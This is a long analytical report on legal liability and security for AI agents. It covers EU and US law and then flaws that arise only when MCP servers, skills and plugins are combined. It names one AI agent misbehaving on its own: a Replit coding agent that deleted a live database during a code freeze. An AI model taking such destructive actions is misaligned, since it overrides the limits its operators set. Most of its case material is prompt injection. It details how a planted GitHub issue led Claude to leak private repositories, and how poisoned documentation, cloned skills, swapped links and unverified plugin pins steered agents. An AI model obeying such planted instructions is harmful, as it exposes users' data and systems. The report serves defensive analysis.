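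The Directive covers a narrow range of losses. Only natural persons can claim, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data they didn't use for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. In the support example, the assistant copies a customer's log into a public issue and leaves the original intact, which is hard to describe as destruction or corruption. The customer may also be a company, which can't claim at all. The victim of this leak would probably get nothing under the Directive, although people named in the log might have a claim under data protection law, most likely against the firm.

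The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start date forward by a day, so the new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Each member state also has to write the Directive into its own law, and some were late in preparing. Matheson reported on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft. In late October, Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Germany as well advanced and Spain as at an early stage.

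The European Parliament is split over bringing back separate liability rules for AI, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. A Green member mocked the idea that such rules threaten innovation: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Italy already has its own rules, in a decree in force since 30 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, people harmed by an AI system can benefit from a presumption that it caused the harm and can sue the liability insurer directly.

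### Suppliers to high-risk systems under the AI Act

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to make a written agreement with whoever supplies its models, tools, services or components. High-risk systems include those that decide about jobs, education or essential services. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers who make a component public under an open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

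An assistant that answers bug reports is almost certainly not high-risk, so the support firm gains nothing from Article 25. That would change if the firm adapted the assistant to sort job applications, because it would then have the duties of a provider and would need agreements with the laboratory and the tracker vendor. If the firm had instead adapted an integrated product for the same purpose, the product's vendor would have to tell the firm about known limitations and failure modes. The vendor could avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand that nobody should turn the product into a high-risk system.

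This approach suits cases where the maintainer can build a safeguard but only the deployer knows how to set it. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes the same division of knowledge. A system's provider knows how it will use the components and how they interact, while a supplier knows about coming updates and newly discovered risks. But Schnurr finds that written agreements fit agents badly. An agent may call a search engine mid-task, and the search engine's operator may never learn that a high-risk system is using it. Such services are often free, but companies rarely offer them under an open-source licence, so the exemption doesn't clearly apply.

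Schnurr recommends limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning that system. Each supplier would then get what it needs from its own suppliers. He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms of service, because he warns that some may otherwise stop offering their components to high-risk systems. His proposal is workable, but many suppliers would probably rule out such uses as a precaution, and a search engine whose results steer an agent would owe the agent's provider nothing. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, though the conclusions are Schnurr's own.

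The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### The example agent, party by party

The table shows how all three laws apply to the support firm's agent if the firm operates in the EU, and if the volunteer and the skill's author publish under open licences and earn nothing from their work. Some entries are interpretations, since courts have not yet applied these rules to agents.

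| Party | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive | AI Act, Article 25, if the agent were high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Probably no duties for a separately hosted model | Liable if the model made the agent defective | Written agreement with the firm |
| Harness project | None if nobody earns money from it; light duties for a foundation that supports it | Exempt unless someone supplies it commercially | Exempt |
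| Tracker vendor | Probably no duties for a purely online service | Liable if its server made the agent defective, even through a later change | Written agreement with the firm |
| Volunteer | None | Exempt | Exempt |
| Skill's author | None | Exempt; plain prose may not be a product anyway | Exempt |
| The firm | None while it keeps the agent in-house; full duties if it sells the agent | Probably liable as the agent's manufacturer | All the duties of a provider |

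The uncertainty about prose comes from the Directive's recitals. As Lexaris reproduces them, information, such as the content of e-books or mere source code, is not a product. A skill is text that people can read, but it also controls what a machine does, so a court could decide either way on whether it is a product.

The registry that listed the skill is not in the table because hosting software on an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it under the Cyber Resilience Act. An online platform can be liable under the Directive, for example if it fails to identify the supplier within a month, but not for exempt software.

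The most surprising gap, in the firm's own row, is that the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require anyone to check the volunteer's file server before it opens customers' logs. The EU can exempt volunteers because a company that sells a product containing their work has to check it, but the support firm isn't selling its assistant. If it sold the assistant to another company, it would have to check the server. This gap probably affects many agents, since a business can assemble one for its own staff in an afternoon.

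### Negligence and contract terms in the United States

In the United States, the outcome would depend mostly on contracts and on negligence law, which is largely state law. A customer suing the support firm for negligence would have to show that the firm owed a duty of care, that it didn't take reasonable care, and that this caused a kind of harm that the law compensates.

Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). A party that skips the precaution is careless if

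B < P × L

For each deployer of the flawed library, B is $500 and P × L is $2,000, so a deployer that does nothing is careless. The maintainer is careless too, because its B is $50,000 and its P × L is $2,000,000. Both parties can therefore be liable for negligence, which is an advantage when prevention needs both, but negligence doesn't identify the party that can prevent the failure more cheaply, as Calabresi's rule does. Courts in many states also don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract. That could defeat the firm's claim against the volunteer even if the volunteer had been careless.

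When the parties have a contract, it often already determines who bears the loss. Software companies commonly disclaim warranties and cap the damages they will pay, often at the fees for the past year. If the support firm paid the laboratory $12,000 a year under such a cap, and a leak cost the firm $300,000, the firm would bear at least $288,000, however badly the model had performed. Widely used open-source licences provide the software "as is" and disclaim liability altogether. Such terms can also leave the customer with the losses an agent causes, and ActuIA gives the bank JPMorgan as an example.

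Defenders of such terms can argue that the customer pays less in return and can buy insurance. This is fair when both sides understand the risk and can bargain over it. A bank could probably negotiate a higher cap with the laboratory, but a small software firm usually has to accept the standard terms. The loss then falls on the party with less bargaining power, which may not be the one that could have prevented it cheaply.

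### How voluntary guidance becomes the measure of care

Hand's formula requires figures that nobody has for a new kind of attack, so a court will look for other evidence of what a careful firm does. In a trial over the leak, the customer's expert might testify that the firm should have confined the file server to one folder. The firm's expert might reply that few small companies do that. If NIST had published a guideline recommending confinement, the customer's lawyer could show it to the jury, and the firm would have to explain why it hadn't followed the guideline.

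No law would have required the firm to follow the guideline. But Wallsten and Lam expect a published NIST standard to become the benchmark for reasonable diligence in negligence cases, which would make it mandatory in practice.

Following common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932, Hand's court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most of the industry didn't supply them. Hand wrote that a whole industry might have been too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, an application's developer couldn't defend an unsafe default solely by showing that everyone else shipped it too.

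NIST has not made its guidance on agents compulsory and doesn't plan to. In January 2026, its *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* said the replies would inform voluntary guidelines and best practices. NIST has since published Riggs and colleagues' summary of the replies. A summary of what companies and researchers recommend is weaker evidence of reasonable care than a guideline would be, but this one records broad agreement on adapting established security principles, which would help a claimant somewhat.

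A court could also turn to older documents, such as NIST's general catalogue of security controls and its framework for managing AI risks. NIST's request refers to both and counts least privilege among existing best practices. The most common recommendation that Wallsten and Lam found in the replies was to extend documents like these instead of writing separate rules for agents. A firm that gave its agent access to the whole disk would have trouble claiming that nobody had warned against it.

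The main danger is that everyone will be held to a standard based on large companies' resources. ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned NIST against assuming that every developer has the capacity of the largest cloud companies. Hand's formula takes the cost of a precaution into account, so a small firm could argue that an expensive measure was unreasonable for it, but the firm would have to pay lawyers to make that argument.

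### Whether liability would drive volunteers away

The volunteer who wrote the file server earns nothing from it. If the law made the volunteer liable for leaks at companies they had never heard of, the easiest precaution would be to delete the server. Deployers would then lose the free software, and some would hurriedly write worse replacements. A company that owned the library in the numerical example could recover the $50,000 by charging each deployer $50, but a volunteer who gives the software away could not. A $2,000,000 claim would also do little to deter someone who could never pay it.

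The EU exempted volunteers and left the duties with companies that make money from their work. According to Heise, the Directive's exemption is meant to avoid harming innovation and research. The Cyber Resilience Act likewise exempts open-source software that its makers don't monetise, and it doesn't count donations as commercial income if the recipient doesn't intend to make a profit. The Act also allows the European Commission to set up voluntary security assessment programmes for open-source projects, but doesn't require it to. Companies, users or public bodies could pay for the assessments.

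This meets most of the objection. A volunteer who publishes code and does nothing further faces little risk under either law. One who begins charging for support faces more, because charging more than the actual cost may make the project a commercial activity, with all the duties of a manufacturer. Heise describes the scope of the exemptions as still under discussion. To avoid a manufacturer's duties, some maintainers may limit what they charge or refuse money that would have paid for better security. It is not yet known how many will do so, because most of the duties have not taken effect.

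Under the exemption, however, nobody has a legal duty to make the $50,000 repair if a volunteer maintains the flawed library and all 1,000 deployers use it in-house. Each deployer will either spend $500 or risk losing $2,000. Requiring companies to help fund the components they depend on would fit Calabresi's aim better than suing the volunteer, because it would pay for the cheapest repair without threatening anyone who works for free.

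The numerical example also assumes that the flaw is in the library, where its maintainer can find it. In the support firm's leak, though, the file server opened a file it was allowed to open, and the tracker published what it received. A court that wanted to make the cheapest avoider pay would first have to decide which of the two components, if either, had a flaw that its maintainer could have avoided.

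## Who answers for flaws that appear only when parts are combined

The support firm's leak is hard to trace to a flaw in either component, because the customer's data became public only when one agent could use both. This is a composition flaw, a weakness that exists only in the combination, so nobody can find it by examining one component alone.

Most proposals so far divide the work by component. Library maintainers would fix their defaults, registries would check each item they list, and courts would look for a defective product. That works as long as each flaw lies in a single component. When a flaw arises only from combining components, someone has to be responsible for the combination. That could be the deployer who combined them, or the host, since every tool call passes through it. Maintainers could also label their tools to show which ones should not be combined.

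### The GitHub demonstration

Anyone may file an issue on a public GitHub repository. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, describes a test account with a public repository for a simple game and several private repositories. The researchers connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, through GitHub's official MCP server. On the game's repository, they filed an issue containing instructions for an agent, then asked Claude to look at the open issues.

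Claude 4 Opus read the issue and followed its instructions. It opened the private repositories and created a pull request on the public one, which revealed details of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

Nobody had tampered with a tool. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* reports that the attack used no bug in the server, which could reach the private repositories because it works through the user's own account. Willison classed the attack as a case of the lethal trifecta in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. Claude models have since become much harder to fool, so the same GitHub issue might well fail today, but the demonstration is still useful for working out who should have prevented the leak.

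| Part | What it did | Whether it was supposed to |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's website | Let a stranger file an issue | Yes; public repositories allow this |
| GitHub's MCP server | Read the issue and the private repositories, then created a pull request | Yes, according to Invariant |
| The model | Followed a stranger's instructions | No, but no specification guarantees that it won't |
| Claude Desktop, the host | Asked the user to confirm each tool call, unless the user had chosen "Always Allow" | Yes |
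| The user | Connected an account with access to every repository | The settings allowed it |

Invariant argues that training can't anticipate what each deployment needs to keep secret, which weakens the case for blaming the model, even though it is the easiest part to blame. The researchers worded their issue as a request to give the game's author more recognition, and some owners would have welcomed the pull request if it had used only public information.

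The server's row is uncertain because the server may have broken MCP's specification. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* that the specification requires servers to sanitize tool output, and GitHub's server evidently passed the instructions on. But sanitizing usually means removing characters that another program would treat as code, and an instruction in plain English contains none. The server also couldn't remove every request from issues without removing most bug reports.

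Invariant concludes that GitHub can't solve the problem on its own by patching its server. That seems too strong for this demonstration, because every step went through GitHub's server, which could have blocked writes to a public repository after reading a private one. The server also has a read-only mode, which should have left Claude without a tool to create the pull request. About 17% of users had enabled it by March 2026, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

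Invariant's conclusion is much stronger when the steps go through different servers. Zheng and colleagues describe a case from Snyk Labs, a security research group. One server fetched web pages, and another converted files to a simple text format. A hidden instruction on a web page led the agent to read a local file through the second server and send the contents out through the first. Fixing either server's own bugs would not have stopped this, and neither maintainer could see the whole sequence.

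### Duties that the official software doesn't enforce

Zheng and colleagues built AgentThread to compare what a protocol's documents require with what its official software kits do. These kits are the libraries developers use to build on the protocol. A person collects the specifications, guides and example code. A partly automated process then extracts each requirement and records whom it binds, where it appears, and whether the text says "must", "should", "may" or nothing definite. The system rejects a record if the passage it cites isn't in the document.

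For each security control, AgentThread also produces a responsibility record, which names the party that the specification makes responsible and states whether the kit enforces the control. The researchers check enforcement by running the kit, or by searching its code for any function that could do the job. Two of MCP's controls turned out quite differently:

| | Sanitizing a tool's output | Stopping a tool's output from triggering file access or outgoing messages |
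|---|---|---|
| What the specification requires | Servers must do it | Nothing definite |
| What the official kit does | Nothing; five test injections passed through unchanged | Nothing |
| Result | A duty that somebody has but the kit doesn't enforce | A duty that belongs to nobody |

The researchers made 35 responsibility records for four protocols, 14 of them for MCP, and found 32 gaps. In 18 of these, the specification assigns the duty but the kit has no mechanism to carry it out. The rest include duties with no clear owner and duties split between parties. The only security control with both an owner and working enforcement was the identity check in Agent Network Protocol, a standard agents use to find and verify one another.

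The 18 unenforced duties support the case for making library maintainers do more, since somebody has already agreed that the work is necessary. They don't prove that every product neglects the work, because a server's author can sanitize output without the library's help. But the researchers also tested three of the MCP project's own example servers, and all 11 kinds of injected text they tried got through.

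### The bridge between two protocols

A bridge is software that carries information from one protocol or server to another. In the support assistant, the harness is the bridge between the file server and the tracker. Zheng and colleagues found that no protocol is responsible for the bridge's security, whether the bridge joins two MCP servers, passes MCP results to other agents, or runs MCP tools inside a coding agent.

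The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a partial exception to that finding, because it makes the host responsible for enforcing security boundaries. But it gives the host no rule for deciding, for example, whether text from a web page may lead the agent to open a private file. A host's maintainers could therefore claim to have met the specification while allowing the leak that Snyk Labs described.

To see what could go wrong at the bridge, the researchers modelled eight pairings in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the steps between them. They wrote 43 security requirements that should still hold when the two sides are joined. A model checker then searched for a sequence of steps that would break each requirement and found one for 30 of them, including five of the seven requirements for two MCP servers in a chain.

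In one sequence, an MCP tool returns text containing an injected instruction. A coordinating program passes the text to a second agent as a task through the Agent2Agent protocol, and an agent further along ends up with more authority than anyone granted it. Neither protocol's log covers the whole path, because the coordinating program that connects them is outside both. Proof of identity didn't prevent this kind of failure. Both pairings that used Agent Network Protocol failed three of their four requirements, because knowing who sent a message doesn't limit what it can make an agent do.

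These results show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. The researchers wrote the requirements themselves, and some of those requirements cover protections that the protocols never guaranteed. The researchers also assumed that injected text can steer the agent, and they didn't estimate how often it would steer a real model. They tested running software or its source code for only two of the eight pairings, and they used MCP documents that predate the July 2026 revision.

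The models are limited to 12 operations. That is enough to show that a harmful sequence exists, but the 13 requirements that passed might still fail in a larger system. The researchers also examined only pairs of protocols, so they could not find a failure that requires three.

Composition flaws are hard to report as well as to find. A researcher who discovers a bug in one server can write to its maintainer. Zheng and colleagues argue that when a flaw comes from combining components, the chain of responsibility has no clear end, and each maintainer who receives the report can answer that their own part works as intended. OX Security received a similar answer about the way MCP starts local servers.

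### Which risky capabilities occur together

The 2026 survey by the security vendor Noma roughly indicates how many deployed tools have the ingredients for a composition flaw. The figures below come from Help Net Security and Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You're Not Governing* (2026).

| What Noma counted | Share |
|---|---|
| MCP servers in organisations that have high-risk capabilities | 76% |
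| Popular skills with at least one risky characteristic | 62% |
| Popular MCP servers that let an agent run arbitrary code | About 25% |
| MCP servers that can change state or data | 60% |
| Skills that can change state or data | 57% |
| Of the MCP servers that can communicate externally, those that also take in untrusted content and reach sensitive data | About 50% |

Only the last figure measures combinations, and only those within a single server. If the support firm connected a server that reads the web to another that reads its files, it would create a risk that Noma's figure for either server doesn't include. The share of whole agents with all three capabilities is probably much higher. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes a separate study in which independent researchers scored 100 publicly available agents. Of these, 98%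 had access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to act on the outside world.

Some of those agents may have strict limits or a person who approves their actions, so the 98% figure doesn't count actual flaws. Such a high figure also makes the lethal trifecta less useful for setting priorities. If nearly every agent has it, a security team with 50 agents needs another way to decide which to examine first.

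Noma paired its figures with real cases. In one, ContextCrush, a developer asks the coding tool Cursor for help, and the agent fetches documentation from a library that an attacker has poisoned. Hidden instructions lead the agent to read the developer's local files and put their contents in a GitHub issue that the attacker controls. The editor, the documentation service and GitHub belong to different companies, and the developer sees what looks like ordinary help with code.

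Security Boulevard cites Noma's report to argue that Meta's Rule of Two has already failed. Its main example is the hijacked Amazon extension, which told an agent to wipe a computer and delete cloud resources without sending any data out. But Meta's rule covers sabotage as well as data theft, and that agent arguably had all three properties. The article's stronger example is a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database of more than 1,200 executives' records during a code freeze, with no attacker involved. Meta wrote its rule to stop prompt injection, so an agent can comply with it and still combine tools disastrously by mistake.

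Skills make it harder to establish which part of a combination caused the harm. The log of an MCP tool call records its inputs and outputs, but the log for a skill may record only that it loaded. If the agent deletes a file ten minutes later, nobody can confidently trace the deletion to a particular sentence in the skill.

### Why nobody can test every combination

A deployer could try to find composition flaws by testing its servers together. For n servers, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. In total, there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more servers.

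| Servers | Pairs | Triples | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |

If each test took an hour, an engineer with ten servers would need just over a week to test every pair, another three weeks to test every triple, and about six months in total to test every combination.

Testing components only in pairs misses flaws that require three or more. Suppose one server reads public web pages, another reads internal notes and a third sends email. An agent with only the web and notes servers can't send anything out. With only notes and email, it reads no outside text that could carry an attack, and with only web and email, it has no private data to leak. Every pair passes, but an agent with all three servers can follow an instruction on a web page to open the notes and email them to the attacker.

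A server usually offers several tools, so the number of possible combinations is much larger. *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the software vendor Island scanned 33,563 server builds with 475,865 tools, or about 14 tools each. Ten servers of that size would have 140 tools, which make 9,730 pairs and 447,580 triples. The order of the calls also matters, because reading a secret and then posting a comment may expose the secret, while posting the comment first is harmless.

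A registry would have even less chance of finding these flaws by testing every combination. The builds that Island scanned make about 563 million pairs, which would take nearly 18 years to test at one second each. Acharya and Gupta also cite a study of some 177,000 tools in which the share that can change something outside the agent, and so do damage, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

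Classifying each server by a few properties, as the trifecta does, would avoid most of these tests, since ten servers need only ten classifications. The three proposals for handling composition flaws differ mainly in who would classify the servers and who would act on the results.

### If the deployer owns the combination

Those who hold the deployer responsible would say that the GitHub user caused the leak by giving one agent access to everything. The US National Security Agency takes roughly this view in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide for organisations that adopt MCP. It attributes the leak to blanket permissions that covered both public and private repositories. The guide refers to malicious or compromised tools, which Invariant's attack didn't need, but the remedy of narrower permissions is sound, because if the server had been able to open only the public repository,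 Claude would have found nothing private to publish.

The NSA advises organisations to group their tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, so that a tool for public data never shares an environment with health records. It also recommends treating every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, and sending outgoing connections through a filter that permits only specific addresses. A deployer can do most of this without knowing which combinations are dangerous. Noma similarly advises limiting what an agent can do, how much it decides alone and whose access it uses.

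The NSA doesn't think deployers can solve the whole problem. It argues that nobody can patch these risks at a single endpoint, and that the remedy has to start with the design of the protocol and of agents' behaviour. It also criticises MCP for offering no way to isolate services from one another. The deployer in the GitHub demonstration was one person using a chat application, who would be unlikely to set up data zones and a filter. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers thought a careful user could avoid the attack by checking each action, but suspected that many would choose "Always Allow".

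### If the host enforces rules across servers

The host can detect a dangerous sequence of calls that no individual server can. For example, Invariant proposed a rule for GitHub that limits an agent to one repository per session. Before each GitHub tool call, software compares the repository with those in earlier calls and blocks the call if they differ. Under this rule, Claude could still have read the malicious issue in the demonstration, but could not have opened the private repositories afterwards.

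The rule doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so a better-worded attack wouldn't get around it. But it covers only a list of GitHub tools, so an agent that also had a file server with access to a copy of the private code could read that code without breaking the rule. The rule would also block some legitimate work, such as copying a fix from a private repository to a public one. Invariant, which sells the software that enforces the rule, says the agent keeps full functionality within its permitted boundaries, but it reports no test of how many ordinary tasks still succeed.

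A more general rule would depend on the kind of data rather than the tool's name. The support firm's harness could block public comments for the rest of a session once the agent had opened another customer's file. The harness's maintainers could supply this mechanism to everyone, but only the firm could specify which files belong to which customer. Separate programs that inspect MCP traffic could do the same job for a harness that lacks the mechanism, but the NSA warns that these programs are still immature.

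This division seems the most promising for flaws between servers because it gives each party work it can do. It also fits the role MCP already gives the host. Zheng and colleagues want protocols to go further and include "composition contracts", which would state what a bridge may pass from one side to the other and who must enforce the limits. Without something like these, each host's maintainers will have to invent their own rules.

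### If components carry labels that others respect

A host can apply general rules only if it has information about what each tool does. MCP already lets servers attach four labels, called hints, to their tools. These indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. If a label is missing, the client should default to the riskiest value.

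In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers accept that these labels don't settle whether a combination is safe. They write that a tool that searches email is neither safe nor dangerous by itself, because the risk lies in the session rather than in any single server. They then had five proposals for new labels or related features, including one on trust and sensitivity that GitHub and OpenAI wrote together after finding gaps in their own use of MCP.

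With such labels, a host could treat a session as tainted once a tool had brought in untrusted text. After that, it would block any tool that could send data out, or ask a person before running it. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a simpler scheme by Tim Kellogg, in which red tools expose the agent to untrusted instructions, blue tools do something that an attacker must not trigger, and the agent avoids mixing the two. Someone has to label every tool and data source, which Kellogg calls a chore, but the work grows with the number of tools, not the number of combinations.

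Labels have two weaknesses that more labelling won't fix. First, a malicious server can be labelled harmless, so under MCP, clients should not rely on labels from servers they don't trust. The support firm might trust the tracker vendor's labels but would have less reason to trust the volunteer's. Second, labels identify a conflict without resolving it. The assistant's job requires both its search tool, which is red because strangers write some of the issues, and its comment tool, which is blue.

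Labeling each search result separately would help with the second problem, because the host could then distinguish an engineer's note from a stranger's report instead of treating every search as untrusted. CaMeL already labels individual pieces of data, but only within one system. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol still listed labels on tool responses, and how those labels should interact with trust, as open questions.

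Labels are not really a substitute for enforcement by the host. The maintainers say that anyone who needs a guarantee should use network controls or a sandbox. In March, no MCP client showed users a tool's labels when asking for approval, so even correct labels from an honest maintainer would have prevented very little.

### A trial that could decide between them

No published trial compares these approaches on composition flaws. Acharya and Gupta estimate that no single existing defence covers more than 34% of the threats they list and that their own combined design would cover 91%, but the 91% figure is theoretical. Both figures count a threat as covered if a defence addresses it, even if the defence does not stop the attack.

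A useful trial would give four groups of deployers the same jobs and the same ten servers. The first group would have no added protection. The second would get written guidance and set its own limits. The third would use a host with cross-server rules switched on by default. The fourth would use a host that acts on the maintainers' labels, some of which the researchers would have deliberately falsified. Attackers who knew about each defence would then try to cause leaks that need at least two servers, some of them three.

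The researchers would have to count completed tasks, wrongly blocked actions, requests for approval and hours of staff time as well as leaks. The tests of CaMeL show why all of these should be measured together. One team measured CaMeL's protection with its policies off, and another ran no attacks when it measured the burden of the policies, so a deployer can't tell how much of a burden the full protection would be.

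There would be little reason to give the host's maintainers a new duty if deployers with guidance needed only a few hours to prevent nearly as many leaks as the host's default rules did. The case for default rules in the host would be much stronger if many deployers left dangerous combinations open, as long as the rules didn't block so much work that people switched them off. Labels would belong in the standard if they reduced wrongly blocked actions without letting the falsely labelled servers through.

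The maintainers should also update some of the servers halfway through the trial. In a set of ten, changing one server means that nine pairs and 36 triples need to be checked again, and a rule or label that fitted the old version may not fit the new one.

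## Who can tell when a component changes after approval

The support firm's engineers can recheck a combination after an update only if they learn that something has changed. Most safeguards also rely on someone noticing changes. A registry vets the version an author submits, a user consents to a tool as it works at the time, and a manufacturer's due diligence covers the component it examined. These checks protect the firm only while the component that runs is the one that was approved.

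People who rely on approval in advance deal with later changes by pinning. The firm fixes each component to one reviewed version, usually by its cryptographic hash, and the harness refuses any file whose hash differs. Others reply that nobody can pin a service that runs on someone else's computers, so somebody has to keep watching it. In OX Security's figures from November 2026, most of the harmful MCP servers it found were already harmful when it first saw them, which is a problem for both positions.

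The table shows four ways in which the support firm could end up running something it never approved.

| What happens | In the support example | What the engineers would notice |
|---|---|---|
| A remote server changes its behaviour | The tracker vendor's server starts sending search terms to another company | Nothing, if the tool descriptions and results look the same |
| An update arrives automatically | The launch command fetches the volunteer's newest release every morning | A new version number, if anyone looks |
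| A skill points to text that somebody replaces | The skill tells the model to read a style guide on the author's website | Nothing; the skill's own hash still matches |
| The harness doesn't verify a pinned version | The harness requests the reviewed file server and receives different code | Nothing; the settings still name the reviewed version |

### Remote servers and abandoned addresses

The tracker vendor can rewrite its code without changing any tool's name or description. The tool-integrity property would still hold, because it covers only definitions. The firm could also miss a change to the laboratory's model, because it knows the model only by a product name.

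A component's operator can change as well as its code. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* covers a September 2026 OX study of 15,465 MCP servers in three public registries. The researchers analysed 5,095 different hostnames, the names that lead a client to a server's computer. More than 2% of them (over 100) no longer led anywhere, and some were for sale. A buyer could put a new server at an address that deployers had approved when somebody else owned it. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) adds that OX found hosts behind consumer tunnels, services that connect a private computer to the internet. A deployer would struggle to find out who controls such a machine from one month to the next.

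OX also tested what a single approval permits by connecting Claude Code to a malicious server. The server first requested a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". It then requested a sensitive file and got it without another prompt. Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour once a user has chosen that option, and that the model's ability to spot malicious content is a best effort and not a security boundary. The test used Haiku 3.5, a small and by then old model. A newer model might have refused, but the permission would have been just as broad, and the user had granted it after seeing only one harmless request.

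### Cloned skills that turned malicious

Skills leave better evidence than remote servers because each version is a file that someone can save and compare. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs a campaign from such records. On 2 July 2026, an attacker copied the whole source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into an account with a similar name. By 5 July, copies of the skills that come with Paperclip had appeared on skills.sh, a public registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. These copies were still identical to the genuine skills, so a reviewer would have been right to approve them.

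On 11 July, the attacker added a set-up guide in seven places. It told agents to download and run a program that collected passwords and access keys. The main skill files still described ordinary work and referred the agent to the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, so a reader who checked only the main file would have missed the malicious instructions. That day, the registry's trending list showed 46,600 installs for six of the skills. By 2 August, the install counters for the whole family had passed 1.7 million.

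Zenity warns that these install counts are not counts of people, because one user can install several of the skills or the same one repeatedly, and it doesn't know how many victims there were. It also doesn't report that installed copies updated themselves. Going by the counters, most installs probably came after 11 July, and those users got a malicious skill from the start. A firm that had kept its reviewed copy from 5 July would have avoided the new instructions, but one that installed the skill on 20 July, relying on a review from two weeks earlier, would have received them.

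Outsiders spotted one of the same attacker's malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, in under two hours and another within one. The skills lasted three weeks, until Zenity ran a large batch of skills in isolation to see what they did. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. So the change was not especially hard to detect, but far fewer people seem to have been checking skills than packages. Only a month before, Trail of Bits had complained in *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) that the channels for skills put shipping ahead of security.

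### A reviewed skill with a replaceable link

The publisher of ClawHub's financial adviser could change its recommendations without editing the skill. AIR, a security company, tested the same weakness in June 2026 with a skill that promised to build a web page using Stitch, Google's design tool. *Fake-Skill umgeht Scanner*, a German blog post, explains that the skill sent the agent to a website for documentation. The address looked like Stitch's, but AIR owned it. The link first led to Google's real documentation, and AIR replaced the page after many people had installed the skill.

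AIR could have used the new page to instruct every agent to download and run a program, but used it only to collect the user's email address. By AIR's account, the skill had passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones built into skills.sh. Those scanners examine the package, which never changed. A hash check would have passed the package for the same reason.

AIR also relied on the reputation of an existing GitHub collection, which had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The collection's maintainers accepted AIR's skill a few days after it was submitted, and AIR then bought an Instagram advertisement. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the submission, the review and the file on GitHub, so those details don't depend on AIR's word. The claim that the skill reached about 26,000 agents does depend on the word of AIR, which sells protection against this kind of attack.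 Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, also attributes the figure to AIR.

A registry could check the linked pages for changes every day, but the owner of a page can show a scanner one text and an agent another. It would be safer to copy the linked text into the skill before the review and stop the agent from fetching instructions anywhere else. Anthropic's directory already forbids tool descriptions that direct the model to outside instructions. The support firm could easily keep its own copy of a style guide. A skill that needs today's exchange rates has to fetch them, but it can treat the result as data with a fixed format, and the harness can reject anything that isn't a number.

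### Plugin4Shell

A firm that pins every file can still be exposed to altered code, as well as altered links. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, a report from 17 September 2026, describes this problem in how four popular coding agents install plugins, which are add-ons from a marketplace. The marketplace can list each plugin with the identifier of one reviewed version. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested that version but did not check that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the pin would still appear intact.

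Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace moved its pin to a newer reviewed version, the attacker's code could therefore reach people who had installed the plugin long before, without any mistake on their part.

The attacker needed control of the repository. AIR argues that such takeovers are common, and counts 925 skills that had been vulnerable to them or lost in them and were in active use on 134,000 agents. For three of the four agents, the attack also needed a host that allows misleading version names, as Bitbucket and privately run hosts do. GitHub rejects such names. AIR demonstrated the attack on all four agents, but this doesn't show that criminals had used the flaw.

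Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Vendor's response | What it left users to do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed the flaw in version 2.1.179, in June | Update |
| Codex | Fixed it in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August | Update |
| GitHub Copilot | Had released no known fix | Check where their plugins' repositories are |
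| Gemini CLI | Will not fix it, because Google is retiring the product | Move to Google's newer agent, Antigravity |

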